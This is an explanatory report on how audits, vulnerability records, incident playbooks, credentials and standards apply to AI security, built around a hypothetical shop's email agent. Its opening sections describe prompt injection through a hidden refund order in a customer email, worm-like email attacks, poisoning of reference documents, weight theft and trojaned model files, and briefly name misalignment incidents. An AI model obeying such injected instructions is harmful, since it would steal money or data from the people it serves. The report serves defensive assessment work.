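# Audits, certifications, vulnerability records and incident-response playbooks for AI security: what is missing and what exists

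## What audits, certifications, vulnerability records and playbooks do, and where AI does not fit them

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems, their data and their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from attack. It also covers protecting other people from AI systems that an attacker has hijacked or that act outside their authority. It is a young branch of cybersecurity, which already has four instruments for deciding how far to trust a computer system and what to do when it fails. An audit examines evidence against stated criteria and ends in findings and an opinion. A certification is an outside body's statement that an organisation, product or system meets a named standard. A vulnerability record is a public entry for one known flaw, with a shared reference number. A playbook is a written procedure for one kind of incident, setting out who does what,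 in what order and on whose authority. The people who do this work often hold credentials, which are personal qualifications such as the CISSP, a long-established security exam.

### One ordinary bug

An invented example shows how audits, certifications, vulnerability records and playbooks fit together. A shop's website lets customers upload photos of damaged goods. The site shrinks the photos with version 4.2 of a small program from an outside vendor. The program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for each photo's title but never checks the title's length. Anyone can therefore send a title long enough to overwrite the neighbouring memory and make the shop's server run their own instructions.

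A security researcher finds this and tells the vendor privately. The vendor repeats the test, gets the same crash and traces it to one line of code. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign identifiers within an agreed scope. One of these, often the vendor itself, then gives the flaw an identifier. The CVE record gives the type of mistake, using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) list. It may also include a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A flaw that any stranger can exploit over the internet without a password scores near the top. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US service, adds severity scores and product data, so that the shop's scanning software can match "version 4.2" against the machines it finds. The vendor publishes version 4.2.1,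 which checks the length of the title and removes the flaw from every server that installs it.

Some months later, an auditor checks whether the shop has followed its own policy of installing critical patches within fourteen days. The auditor picks a sample of servers, compares the installation dates with the policy and records the exceptions. A certification body may use that work to certify the shop against a management-system standard, which concerns how an organisation runs its processes and includes little on how well its website resists attack. An accreditation body has already checked that the certification body is competent. If attackers got in before the patch was installed, the shop's response team follows its playbook to cut the server off, keep the logs, rebuild the machine from a clean copy and tell the people affected.

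The routine depends on several facts about the bug: it is in the code of a numbered version, a patch removes it, the same test gives the same result each time, and one vendor is responsible for the repair.

### Five attacks on an email agent

Now suppose the shop replaces part of its customer service with an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools. The agent reads incoming email, searches customer records and can issue refunds. The shop rents the agent's language model from a developer over the internet. A third company sells the connector that links the model to the mailbox, the customer database and the payment system. The shop wrote the agent's standing instructions and keeps a folder of policy documents for it to consult.

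The most obvious attack on this agent is prompt injection, in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. For example, a customer could email a complaint about a broken lamp and include, in white letters on a white background, an order to refund the last five purchases. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to models receiving data and instructions through a single channel. They distinguish direct injection, which a system's own user types in, from indirect injection, which a third party plants in material the model will read, as in the lamp email. The taxonomy also describes attacks on email assistants, including one that makes the model forward private mail to the attacker and another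 that spreads like a computer worm by making the model send copies of the attack to everyone in the address book.

Data poisoning is tampering with training or reference data to change how a model behaves. In a slide presentation, Vassilev says an attacker has to poison only about 0.001% of the training data. The email agent's policy folder is an easier target than its training data. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which one crafted document in such a reference collection was enough to steer a model's answers.

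In model extraction, an attacker sends a model carefully chosen queries and works out details of its design or weights from the replies. Researchers have used this method to recover the internal width and one layer of commercial language models, which is far from a full copy. A cruder way to get a full copy is to steal the files that contain the weights. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda for the field, that weights are hard to guard because a computer has to decrypt them to use them, and that one compromised insider could carry off years of research in minutes.

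The last attack is tampering with model files, which matters most to companies that download a model and run it themselves. An altered file may contain a trojan, a hidden change that leaves the model behaving normally until a chosen signal appears in its input.

### Where the routine breaks down

No single line of code let the lamp email through. The connector delivered the message correctly, and the model processed the text as language models normally do. Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024) argue in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* that CVE, CWE and the NVD suit static flaws in code but have no proper place for flaws that come from training data or a model's behaviour. Poisoning is hard to record for the same reason. Extraction fits these records even less well, because the attacker may use only queries that any paying customer could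 send.

**Versions.** Fazelnia and colleagues also object that a severity score soon goes out of date because AI systems keep learning from new data. That is too strong for an agent like the shop's, because the weights of a rented language model normally stay fixed between releases. But the developer may update the model without changing the product name, and the shop may reword its instructions or add a document to the folder. If that document is poisoned, the agent starts to behave differently though no version number has changed, so a scanner that matches version numbers finds nothing.

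**Patches.** Developers can train a model to resist injected instructions and put filters around it. Vassilev and colleagues list many such defences but still judged the models of early 2025 highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection. They recommend, among other things, designing the surrounding system on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if an attacker can reach it. For the shop, this could mean capping refunds and having a human approve any above the cap. This limits the loss but doesn't fix the flaw, so there is no installed patch for an auditor to check. Poisoning is also hard to undo, because retraining is expensive and attackers have recovered data that developers had supposedly made a model "unlearn". If a model's weights are stolen, the thief still has the model even after the developer fixes the vulnerability that allowed the theft.

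**Repeatable tests.** Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same malicious email may fail on one try and work on the next. Suppose that it works once in fifty tries and that the tries are independent. An auditor who sends it ten times will see no failure in about 82% of audits (0.98 to the tenth power). An attacker who sends it two hundred times has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so the auditor's clean result is accurate but gives almost no assurance against such an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues make the general point that evaluations capture one moment and may understate what attackers with more time, money or luck could find. A trojan is even harder to catch, because the model passes every test that doesn't include the signal that activates it.

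**Responsibility can be split among several vendors.** When the agent refunds a stranger, the model's developer, the connector's maker and the shop can each blame the other two. Even a well-organised vulnerability record does not settle who is responsible. Fazelnia and colleagues fill in a specimen entry for an attack that reveals whether a given person's data was in a training set. It lists Google's and Amazon's cloud services as the affected products and Facebook as the model's creator. Its remedies, such as rounding the model's scores or reporting fewer of them, make the attack harder but don't end it. Responsibility is also divided during an incident. Gekker and colleagues assign disabling the affected application and containing compromised integrations to the organisations that deploy AI, and revoking access or returning to an earlier, safe copy of the model to the model's provider.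 The shop cannot roll back a model it rents, and the developer may not be able to see the shop's refunds, so a playbook written for only one of them is incomplete.

The old instruments are still useful here. The connector is ordinary software with ordinary bugs. Some file formats let a model file carry code that runs when somebody loads it, so the file can deliver a familiar kind of malware. A theft of weights may well begin with a stolen password. Gekker and colleagues count data leaks and privacy breaches among the incidents that established response practice already covers. They put model theft, attacks on a model's integrity, manipulated inputs and incidents of misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its operators did not intend) largely outside it. They advise extending existing practice and building new tools only where AI needs them.

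### What specialists ranked, and how

The agenda by Gekker and colleagues, published in July 2026, is also the most systematic attempt here to find out whether specialists see a gap. Researchers from Irregular, an AI security company, and RAND, an American research organisation, invited 30 experts to scoping interviews, held five interviews and used them to list about 60 possible projects. Fourteen people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then added ideas at a workshop and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. The final list had 68 projects. Seven other experts, out of roughly 20 invited, rated the effort each project would take, and two researchers searched public sources for existing work on each project.

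The team converted the importance ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the scoring guide, and averaged them. It then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The "+1" stands for the new project, which the formula assumes will contribute an equal share alongside whatever others are already doing.

In the published rankings, incident-response playbooks come third for cost-effectiveness, auditing protocols seventh for importance, and information and incident sharing second for importance. These positions partly reflect editing. The team merged three related projects on sharing into one. It also left auditing out of the cost-effectiveness list, since auditing already appeared in the importance list. The scores underneath look like this:

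| Project as rated | Average importance (−10 to 100) | Rank for importance | Cost-effectiveness | Rank for cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government sharing threat intelligence with AI developers | 46.75 | 2 | 0.14 | outside top ten |
| Organisations for sharing information across industry and government | 37.89 | 7 | 0.08 | outside top ten |
| Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 8 | 1.74 | 2 |
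| Protocols for sharing AI security incidents | 32.50 | outside top ten | 0.59 | 7 |
| Incident-response recommendations | 11.50 | outside top ten | 1.00 | 4 |

The second-place ranking for "incident sharing" refers to governments passing intelligence to AI developers, not to companies reporting their own incidents. Playbooks rank high because the experts thought them cheap for what they would achieve. Few of the fourteen experts can have thought them vital, because an average of 11.50 on that scale means at most about one gave the top mark.

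The ranking is also sensitive to small changes. With fourteen raters, one person changing a 4 to a 5 raises a project's average by about 6.4 points, enough to move auditing from eighth place to fourth. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the panel was small and recruited largely through professional networks, and that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings. They also could not fully count work that companies and governments keep private. Their idea of AI security is broader than the one used here and includes using AI to write safer code.

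Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells audits, security assessments and red teaming (testing a system by attacking it with permission) to AI developers and governments. The paper's disclosure statement says that the recommendations could enlarge that market and that Irregular's staff helped to design the interviews and the workshop. RAND sent the paper to reviewers who had no financial interest and asked them to look for this kind of bias. It is unclear whether the edits to the rankings favor Irregular. They removed auditing from second place in the cost-effectiveness list, which is unlikely to help a company that sells audits, but they also moved specifications for red teaming up from third to second.

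The study is decent evidence that a group of senior specialists wanted better playbooks and audits, but poor evidence about which should come first. Others share this concern. *Securing AI Systems* (D'Amico, 2026) describes a two-day meeting at the US National Academies whose topics included how to adapt existing cybersecurity tools to AI. None of this shows that such tools are missing. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, Irregular's announcement of the agenda, says the field "currently lacks common tools of this kind". The agenda itself is more qualified. It notes numerous existing efforts on incident response and recommends reviewing them before starting a new one.

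### Four questions

"Missing" can mean that nobody has written the document, or that the document exists and nobody follows it, and the remedies are quite different. Four questions separate the cases:

1. Is there a published text specific to AI security? A general security standard that never mentions models or agents does not count, however useful the shop may find it.
2. Is there an independent body to apply it? The auditor in the bug story did not work for the shop, and an accreditation body had vouched for the organisation that issued the certificate. A checklist that a company fills in about itself has neither safeguard.
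3. Do organisations use it, or does a law, a regulator or a customer require it? Publication alone changes nothing in the shop's mailroom.
4. Is there evidence that it works? Gekker and colleagues call for studies of whether security assessments find real vulnerabilities, whether different assessors reach the same result and whether organisations that score well go on to suffer fewer incidents. They warn that without tests of real security outcomes, companies may learn to satisfy the auditor while their defences stay as they were.

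## Judging whether people are qualified: CISSP and the newer AI security exams

The shop needs someone to secure its email agent. Employers often judge security specialists by their credentials, and one of the best known is the CISSP (Certified Information Systems Security Professional), issued by the nonprofit association ISC2. ISC2 says that every part of the CISSP exam covers AI, but AI hardly appears in the official exam outline. ISC2 and several other organisations are creating separate exams for AI security.

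### What the CISSP tests

The CISSP requires five years of full-time work in at least two of the exam's eight subject areas (ISC2 calls them "domains"). A relevant degree or another approved credential can replace one of those years. People without the experience can pass the exam first and become an "Associate of ISC2", which gives them six years to gain it.

The CISSP exam lasts three hours and has 100 to 150 questions, many of them multiple choice. It is adaptive, so the computer chooses each question based on how the candidate has done so far. The passing grade is 700 points out of 1,000. According to ISC2's *CISSP Certification Exam Outline Summary*, the CISSP was the first information security credential to meet ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that issue credentials to people. An outside accreditor therefore checks how ISC2 runs the exam, a check that training companies'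 course certificates usually lack.

ISC2 decides what to examine through a job task analysis, in which volunteers who already hold its credentials identify the knowledge, skills and abilities that current jobs require (ISC2, 2025). ISC2 turns the results into an outline, volunteers write questions to fit it, other specialists review the questions, and a panel sets the passing standard. The cycle takes three years. ISC2 announced in *Changes to CISSP Exam Weighting* (2023) that a new outline would replace the May 2021 one on 15 April 2024. That outline is still in force and reflects jobs as they were in 2023 or earlier, before agents like the shop's were common. If ISC2 keeps to its cycle, the next outline should arrive around spring 2027, though that date is an inference from the earlier ones.

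A job task analysis is a sensible way to keep an exam close to real work, but it is slow to reflect new kinds of work because a task enters the exam outline only after enough practitioners already do it.

### Two mentions in 62 tasks

The outline divides the eight domains into 62 numbered tasks, most with a list of examples. AI appears under two of these tasks. The table compares those mentions with the topics in *Exam Guidance for Artificial Intelligence*, which ISC2 (2026) published in April to explain where AI fits into its exams.

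| CISSP domain | Weight | Tasks | AI in the outline | AI in ISC2's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and risk management | 16% | 12 | An example of a trend to include when reviewing staff training | Governing models, vetting AI suppliers |
| Asset security | 10% | 6 | None | Protecting training data and model weights |
| Security architecture and engineering | 13% | 10 | None | Defending against prompt injection, making models explain their output |
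| Communication and network security | 13% | 3 | None | Isolating training systems, using AI to spot unusual traffic |
| Identity and access management | 13% | 6 | None | Limiting what agents can access, using AI to spot unusual logins |
| Security assessment and testing | 12% | 5 | None | Red teaming models, using AI to find vulnerabilities |
| Security operations | 13% | 15 | AI-based tools for detecting and preventing attacks | Responding to attacks on models, using AI to sort alerts |
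| Software development security | 10% | 5 | None | Checking AI-written code, vetting machine-learning libraries |

The CISSP exam outline mentions AI twice. One mention is about keeping a company's security training up to date, and lists AI between cryptocurrency and blockchain. The other is about using AI to defend ordinary systems. Neither is about securing an AI system, and the outline does not mention prompt injection, data poisoning or model weights.

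The guidance is much closer to what the shop needs, although about half of the text in four of the eight domains is about AI as a defensive tool. ISC2 says its CISSP chapter is based on the April 2024 outline and claims to weave "AI-specific security tasks and subtasks across all eight domains" of that outline. Taken literally, this claim is false, because the outline has no AI-specific task and six of its domains contain no mention of AI.

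It is probably also wrong to say that the CISSP does not cover AI at all. The outline's tasks are broad, and the lists underneath them are only examples. A question about how much access to give an AI agent would fit easily under the task on managing accounts, which already includes accounts that software uses. ISC2 can also add questions between outlines. Its chief executive, Scott Beale, told Axios that the association had added AI-related questions to all nine of its exams in 2025 (*New credential aims to measure AI security skills*, 2026).

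Outsiders cannot tell how much of the CISSP exam covers AI, because the live questions are secret. ISC2's guidance is useful as a study list and shows what ISC2 wants its credential holders to know, but it does not give the number of AI questions or their difficulty. It also cannot show that a particular CISSP holder ever faced one, since an adaptive exam gives different people different questions. If 5 of 125 questions concerned attacks on AI, someone who got all five wrong could still pass on the other 120, because the passing grade applies to the exam as a whole.

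In ISC2's *Q and A Advancing AI Security Together* (2026), Donna Butterbaugh and Thomas Jackson, the staff members who lead work on its new AI exam, say the guidance was meant to make the public more aware of what the association was already doing.

The chapter on Certified in Cybersecurity (CC), ISC2's entry-level credential, is another reason for caution. In April, ISC2 labelled the chapter as based on the CC outline due in September 2026, but it used the old outline's domain names. The September outline replaces one of those domains, on business continuity, disaster recovery and incident response, with "Security Governance". Whoever wrote the chapter apparently did not work through the new outline task by task. ISC2 (2026) expanded the chapter in the September update.

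### What changed in the 2026 outlines

The clearest sign that AI is entering the ordinary exams is the new outline for the Certified Cloud Security Professional (CCSP), ISC2's credential for people who secure cloud services. ISC2's *CCSP Certification Exam Outline* (2026), in force since 1 August, has 38 tasks, five of which mention AI. Two are entirely about AI. One covers understanding AI and machine learning, including how to check where data comes from, and the other covers the privacy and security of datasets and models. A third task, on training developers, lists a well-known catalogue of the ten main risks in language-model applications, including prompt injection.

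The new CCSP outline improves on the CISSP's two passing mentions of AI. ISC2 says in its guidance that the outline "explicitly integrates AI security across all six domains", but AI appears in only four. Both AI tasks require candidates only to "comprehend", which is less demanding than the designing, applying or implementing that other tasks require.

The CC outline that took effect on 1 September is harder to assess. ISC2 says that basic AI topics run throughout it, but none of the domain-by-domain changes listed in the same announcement is about AI. They concern governance, identity management, cloud security, threat intelligence and quantum-resistant encryption.

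### Exams written for AI security

By July 2026 ISC2 had concluded that adding questions to old exams was not enough. It announced a separate credential, saying that the profession "lacks a globally recognized standard for validating AI security expertise" (ISC2, 2026). In the April guidance, however, ISC2 had assured employers that its existing credentials were on the leading edge of AI security. Casey Marks, its chief operating officer, reconciled the two positions in Network World's *ISC2 seeks input from IT pros for AI security certification* by saying that AI security is becoming both a baseline skill for everyone and a specialism for a few. His explanation is plausible, but it also gives ISC2 a reason to sell a new exam alongside the old ones.

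The new exam does not have a name yet. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (2026), about 10,000 volunteers contributed to its job task analysis. ISC2 was looking for 3,000 people to take a pilot version in December 2026 and hoped to open the exam to everyone in the first quarter of 2027. It has six domains:

- AI concepts and security fundamentals
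- governance, ethics, risk and compliance
- data management, privacy and model security
- secure architecture, engineering and access management
- secure operations and incident response
- threats, testing and lifecycle management

Candidates need four years of paid work in cybersecurity or AI, including two in cybersecurity and one in at least two of the exam's domains. An active CISSP or CCSP replaces this entire requirement. Someone with either certification who has spent five years securing office networks and has never worked with a language model can therefore qualify just by passing the exam.

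ISACA, an association best known for credentials in IT auditing, introduced two AI credentials earlier, in 2025, both for people who already hold a senior credential. Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) is for people with a CISSP or ISACA's own credential for security managers, the CISM. Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) is for people with ISACA's auditing credential, the CISA, or a comparable one, according to ISACA's *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management*. AAISM holders have to renew every three years through continuing education, according to *Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM)*, an entry in O*NET OnLine, a US database of occupations. ISACA has since added Advanced in AI Risk, a credential for risk specialists. Its exam has 90 questions, with 37% of the weight on governance and on fitting AI into a company's existing risk framework.

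EC-Council, the training company that created the Certified Ethical Hacker credential, has a more technical exam, Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP), which covers finding vulnerabilities in language models, simulating attacks on them and hardening the systems around them. It was one of four AI credentials the company announced in February 2026, in a release carried by The Hacker News as *EC-Council Expands AI Certification Portfolio to Strengthen U.S. AI Workforce Readiness* (2026). The other three cover basic AI literacy, managing AI programmes, and responsible AI governance and ethics. EC-Council added another AI credential, CAIGA, in November.

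The form of an exam matters as much as its syllabus. ISACA's exams are multiple choice, which tests reasonably well whether a manager can recognise a sensible control, but poorly whether someone can break an AI agent. CompTIA, which issues many entry-level IT credentials, mixes multiple choice with short simulated tasks in its exams, including SecAI+, its 2026 AI security exam. GIAC, the exam body linked to the SANS Institute's training courses, also has AI exams, and some of its exams require candidates to work on live virtual machines. An employer hiring a tester should ask which kind of exam the applicant passed.

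The word "certificate" can also mislead. In this field it often means that somebody finished a course, while a credential like the CISSP also requires work experience and regular renewal. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, worked with Northeastern University on Trusted AI Safety Expert, a programme due to launch in late 2025. The alliance's *Be the First to Explore CSA's AI Safety Certification* uses both "certificate" and "certification program" for it in a single sentence.

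If the shop hires a testing firm instead of an employee, it can look for an accreditation from CREST, a membership body for security-testing companies. In August 2026 CREST introduced an accreditation for security testing of AI. It applies to the firm, so it doesn't show that the person the firm sends has passed an exam. CREST has a separate accreditation for penetration testing that uses AI as a tool, possibly on an ordinary website, so a firm with only that accreditation may never have attacked an agent.

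### Five tasks for the email agent

Securing the shop's agent involves at least five pieces of work. In the table, "general" means the outline includes the skill without mentioning AI, and "AI" means the document applies the skill to AI systems. The last column is based on the titles of the new exam's six domains.

| Task | CISSP outline, 2024 | Guidance on the CISSP, 2026 | CCSP outline, 2026 | ISC2's new AI exam |
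|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent's access and cap its refunds | General | AI | General | AI |
| Attack the agent with emails that contain hidden orders | General | AI | General, plus the list of ten language-model risks | AI |
| Keep poisoned documents out of the policy folder | General | AI | AI | AI |
| Vet the outside connector and the rented model | General | AI | General | Not in the titles |
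| Respond when an attack on the agent succeeds | General | AI | General | AI |

The CISSP outline covers all five as general skills: least privilege (giving each account only the access it needs), penetration testing, data handling, supplier risk and incident management. Nothing in it shows that a candidate can apply these skills to a language model. The guidance appears to cover everything in the table, but it is the weakest evidence there because it is a description of the exam, not the syllabus itself.

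EC-Council's COASP matches the second task best. ISACA's AAISM suits the manager who decides which of the five tasks the shop will pay for, and AAIA suits the auditor who later checks whether they were done. An AAIA holder would be a poor fit for attacking the agent, as would a COASP holder for writing the shop's AI policy.

### How far general security knowledge carries over

The shop could reasonably decide that an experienced CISSP is enough, because the most dependable protections for the agent are old ideas. If an attacker sends two hundred copies of the email that works one time in fifty, about four will succeed. With automatic refunds capped at $50, the expected loss is around $200, and setting that cap requires no knowledge of how a language model works. NIST's taxonomy of attacks recommends the same approach. The connector, the mailbox password and the server logs are also ordinary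 security problems.

General security knowledge can mislead people when a familiar remedy, such as input validation, seems as though it should work but doesn't. In an ordinary attack on a database, the attacker types a command into a form that expects a name. Programmers can stop this almost completely by separating commands from data in the request. A language model receives both through a single channel, so it has no such dependable separation. A filter may catch an instruction hidden in white text on a white background, but it will probably miss the same instruction politely reworded as part of a complaint.

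ISC2's guidance makes this mistake easier to make. It recommends "robust input-validation mechanisms" against prompt injection, but its CISSP chapter does not warn that they will be incomplete. A specialist who learned about injection from databases could install a filter, send ten test emails, see no refunds and report that the problem is fixed. Marks himself told Network World that security teams have significant gaps in their knowledge of prompt injection, data poisoning and model inversion, an attack that reconstructs private training data from a model's answers.

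General security experience seems the better starting point for limiting the damage, and AI-specific knowledge seems necessary for testing the agent and knowing which protections to distrust. The entry rules of the new exams also favour general experience, since ISACA requires AAISM candidates to hold a general security credential and ISC2 accepts one in place of AI experience. But these rules are weak evidence that general experience should come first, because they also help both organisations sell to their hundreds of thousands of existing members.

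### What the skills surveys measure

The most quoted figure comes from ISC2's 2025 workforce study. Among participants whose security team had at least one skills need, 41% named AI, more than any other skill (ISC2, 2026). "AI" here could mean securing AI systems, using AI tools to sort alerts, or both. The two require very different skills.

Other surveys are less relevant. ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI in their work and found that 65% were spending more time deciding when to trust its recommendations. This finding is useful for understanding AI as a tool, but it gives almost no indication of how many respondents could defend an agent from prompt injection.

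When EC-Council introduced courses and exams that it sells, it cited an estimate by the research firm IDC that unmanaged AI risk could reach $5.5 trillion worldwide. It also cited a projection by the consultancy Bain & Company that 700,000 Americans will need retraining in AI and cybersecurity. Neither figure measures a shortage of people who can secure AI systems.

Much of the talk of a skills gap also comes from organizations with a commercial interest in it. ISC2 (2026) described people with both AI and cybersecurity expertise as uncommon while recruiting volunteers to build its new exam, and in November it launched an AI Security Academy to train them (ISC2, 2026). Gekker and colleagues' panel of specialists also wanted more work on AI security, though some of the researchers behind that study had commercial interests too. These interests don't make the claim false, but they do mean that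 the size of the gap is mostly a guess.

More basically, nobody can count the shortage of AI security workers until employers agree on what the job is. In Infosecurity Magazine's *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (2026), Beale says that a bank and a hospital still describe these jobs very differently. The coalition, which ISC2 is forming with employers, standards bodies and others, plans to produce guides for writing job descriptions by spring 2027.

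### Whether a credential predicts good work

The shop mainly needs to know whether people who pass these exams go on to secure agents better than people who don't. ISC2's December pilot of its exam cannot show this. A pilot with thousands of candidates can show which questions are confusing, whether strong candidates do better than weak ones on each question, and whether the scores are consistent. A fair exam needs these checks, but it could pass all of them and still fail to measure how well someone can secure agents.

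To test the prediction, researchers could ask three groups to find and repair the flaws in the same deliberately flawed email agent: CISSP holders, people who also hold an AI credential, and people with neither. They would then count the flaws each group found and measure how much money an attacker could still steal after the repairs. The groups must have similar years of experience, because CISSP holders have worked in security for years and might do well for that reason alone. ISC2 has so far defended its new exam by citing practitioners' input and employers' demand, neither of which can replace such a comparison.

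Without waiting for that research, the shop can give each applicant a copy of the agent with fake customers and fake money, and half a day to attack and repair it. A good applicant will send the same malicious email many times, check the policy folder as well as the inbox, and limit refunds even after the filter appears to work. The shop has to prepare the exercise and pay each applicant for a few hours, and half a day is too short to test skills such as handling a real incident under pressure. But the exercise tests the job the shop is hiring for, which no exam outline published so far can guarantee.

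## Choosing a standard or certificate for an AI system

The shop can give a job applicant a copy of its email agent and half a day to attack it, but it can't easily run a similar test with every company that wants to sell it software. Suppose the shop stops maintaining its own agent and considers buying a finished one, and the vendor's website displays two AI certificates, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. An auditor can grant the first without sending the agent an email, while the second involves thousands of simulated attacks.

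Some AI standards cover how a company runs its processes, others list security controls, and a few schemes test how a finished product behaves.

### How the company runs its processes

ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for managing information security. To get a certificate, a company decides which parts of its business to include, lists the risks to the information there, chooses controls to reduce them and keeps records showing that it follows its plan. Auditors from a certification body read the records, interview staff and check samples. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The standard's controls on passwords, suppliers and logs apply to AI agents as they do to other software, though the standard isn't specific to AI.

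ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same method to AI. The company must also assess how its AI systems could affect people and define how it will check that they work as intended. Those checks may include attacks, but the standard doesn't set a number of attacks or a maximum success rate. A careful auditor would probably ask why a vendor of email agents had left prompt injection off its list of risks, but the vendor still decides how much of that risk to accept.

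ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is a standard for certification bodies. It covers what their auditors need to know about AI and how they should plan an audit, so that an accreditation body can check the certification bodies against it. The American audit firm Schellman (2026) says it was the first certification body that ANAB, a US accreditor, accredited for ISO/IEC 42001.

A buyer should check that a certificate carries an accreditation body's mark, because unaccredited firms can issue certificates too. The buyer should also check the scope, since a company can certify the department that runs its internal chatbot and leave out the team that builds its email agent.

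### Lists of security controls

NIST has two projects on which controls an AI system needs, and it had finished neither by late 2026.

The first is the Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and planned a fuller draft for 2026. In mid-November 2026, NIST's web page for the profile still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The law firm Goodwin Procter points out in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) that the draft offers considerations, not requirements, and is voluntary for most organisations. A vendor therefore cannot fail it, so a claim to follow it would mean little to the shop.

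The second project adapts SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, to AI. NIST calls each adapted selection an overlay. In an outline for the first overlay, NIST (2026) describes matching the attacks in its own taxonomy to controls in the catalogue and rewriting those controls for AI. The least-privilege control, for example, would apply to models and data pipelines as well as to human users. The proposed controls include penetration testing.

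That first overlay is for predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts machine breakdowns or screens job applications. NIST planned to publish a draft of it by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027, with the overlay for agents last. In early December, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed nothing newer than the January outline. The shop is unlikely to have a final overlay for its agent before late 2027.

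Both projects have also changed their names. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so the overlays were renamed from COSAiS to COSIS. NIST did not change its older documents, so anyone looking for this guidance has to search for both the old and new names.

Europe has a finished standard, EN 304 223, which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted on 8 December 2025 and announced in January. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out 13 principles that run from a system's design to its disposal. They include documenting prompts, testing the system and monitoring its behaviour. ETSI cites indirect prompt injection as one reason AI needs its own security standard. A separate guide applies the requirements to particular cases. One of them, according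 to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), is a company's customer chatbot, which is close to what the shop wants.

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse EN 304 223 and withdraw any standard that conflicted with it. That deadline did not oblige companies to follow the standard, and it is unclear who should judge whether they do. ETSI refers assessors to a companion document, TS 104 216, which was still in development in January, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. If a vendor claims to meet EN 304 223, a buyer should ask who checked, because the vendor may have assessed itself.

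Two American organisations already offer AI security assessments whose results a vendor can display. The Cloud Security Alliance published its AI Controls Matrix, which has 243 control objectives, in 2025. A company can complete a self-assessment questionnaire or go further and hire an outside auditor. HITRUST, best known for certifying security in healthcare, has offered an AI security certification since late 2024. HITRUST-approved firms examine the controls, and HITRUST reviews their work and issues the certificate.

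An assessor using any of these lists can confirm that the vendor has a filter for malicious instructions, a policy that requires it and a log that records it, without learning whether the filter works.

### Tests of the product

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also deals in insurance for them. According to Schellman's announcement, AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects and reports on the audit evidence. AIUC repeats the tests every quarter, using thousands of attack scenarios drawn from real incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard, lists prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe use of tools among the risks tested. The vendor must also run its own programme of attack tests, according to *What is AIUC-1* by the consultancy CompliancePoint.

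These are the tests the shop needs, but AIUC may not be impartial when it judges the results. It helps the vendor fix any gaps, then tests the system and decides whether to certify it, all against its own standard. ISO's rules forbid an accredited certification body from advising a client on the management system it is going to certify, because a body is unlikely to fail a client that followed its advice. Schellman's part in the audit reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

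The insurance could benefit the shop, because an insurer that pays when an agent fails has a reason not to certify weak agents. But this only helps if AIUC or its partners carry a meaningful share of the losses and the policy covers the kind of failure the shop fears.

AIUC-1 is also young. The page *AIUC-1* on the software-quality site arc42 describes it as a commercial initiative driven by one small company, and *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* argues that its worth will depend on its structure, governance and market acceptance. More than 60 security executives belong to the AIUC-1 consortium. Their membership suggests that large buyers want such a certificate, but it is not evidence that certified agents suffer fewer attacks.

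Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three schemes that the British Standards Institution (BSI) announced on 14 October 2026. One prepares makers of biometric systems for European rules. Another examines how a company manages the risks of a particular AI product, and awards a certificate and the BSI Mark of Trust. The third tests finished applications built on language models.

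For the email agent, the third scheme has the advantage of examining the whole application, including the customer's own data, prompts and filters. But none of the measures that Biometric Update lists involves an attacker. They are correct answers, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and the quality of summaries. An agent could score well on all five and still obey the white text in the lamp email.

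| Standard or scheme | Status | Who assesses | Evidence | Does the assessor attack the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | In force, 2022 edition | Certification bodies | Risk records, policies, interviews, samples | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | In force since 2023 | Certification bodies, under ISO/IEC 42006 | The same, plus assessments of AI risks and effects on people | Not required |
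| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | Nobody | None | No |
| NIST AI overlays | Outline of the first overlay | Nobody yet | None yet | Penetration testing proposed as a control |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Adopted December 2025 | Possibly the vendor itself | Records of meeting 13 principles | Testing is one of the principles |
| AI Controls Matrix | Published 2025 | The vendor or an outside auditor | Answers about each control | Not required |
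| HITRUST AI certification | Introduced 2024 | Firms approved by HITRUST | Proof of each control | Not required |
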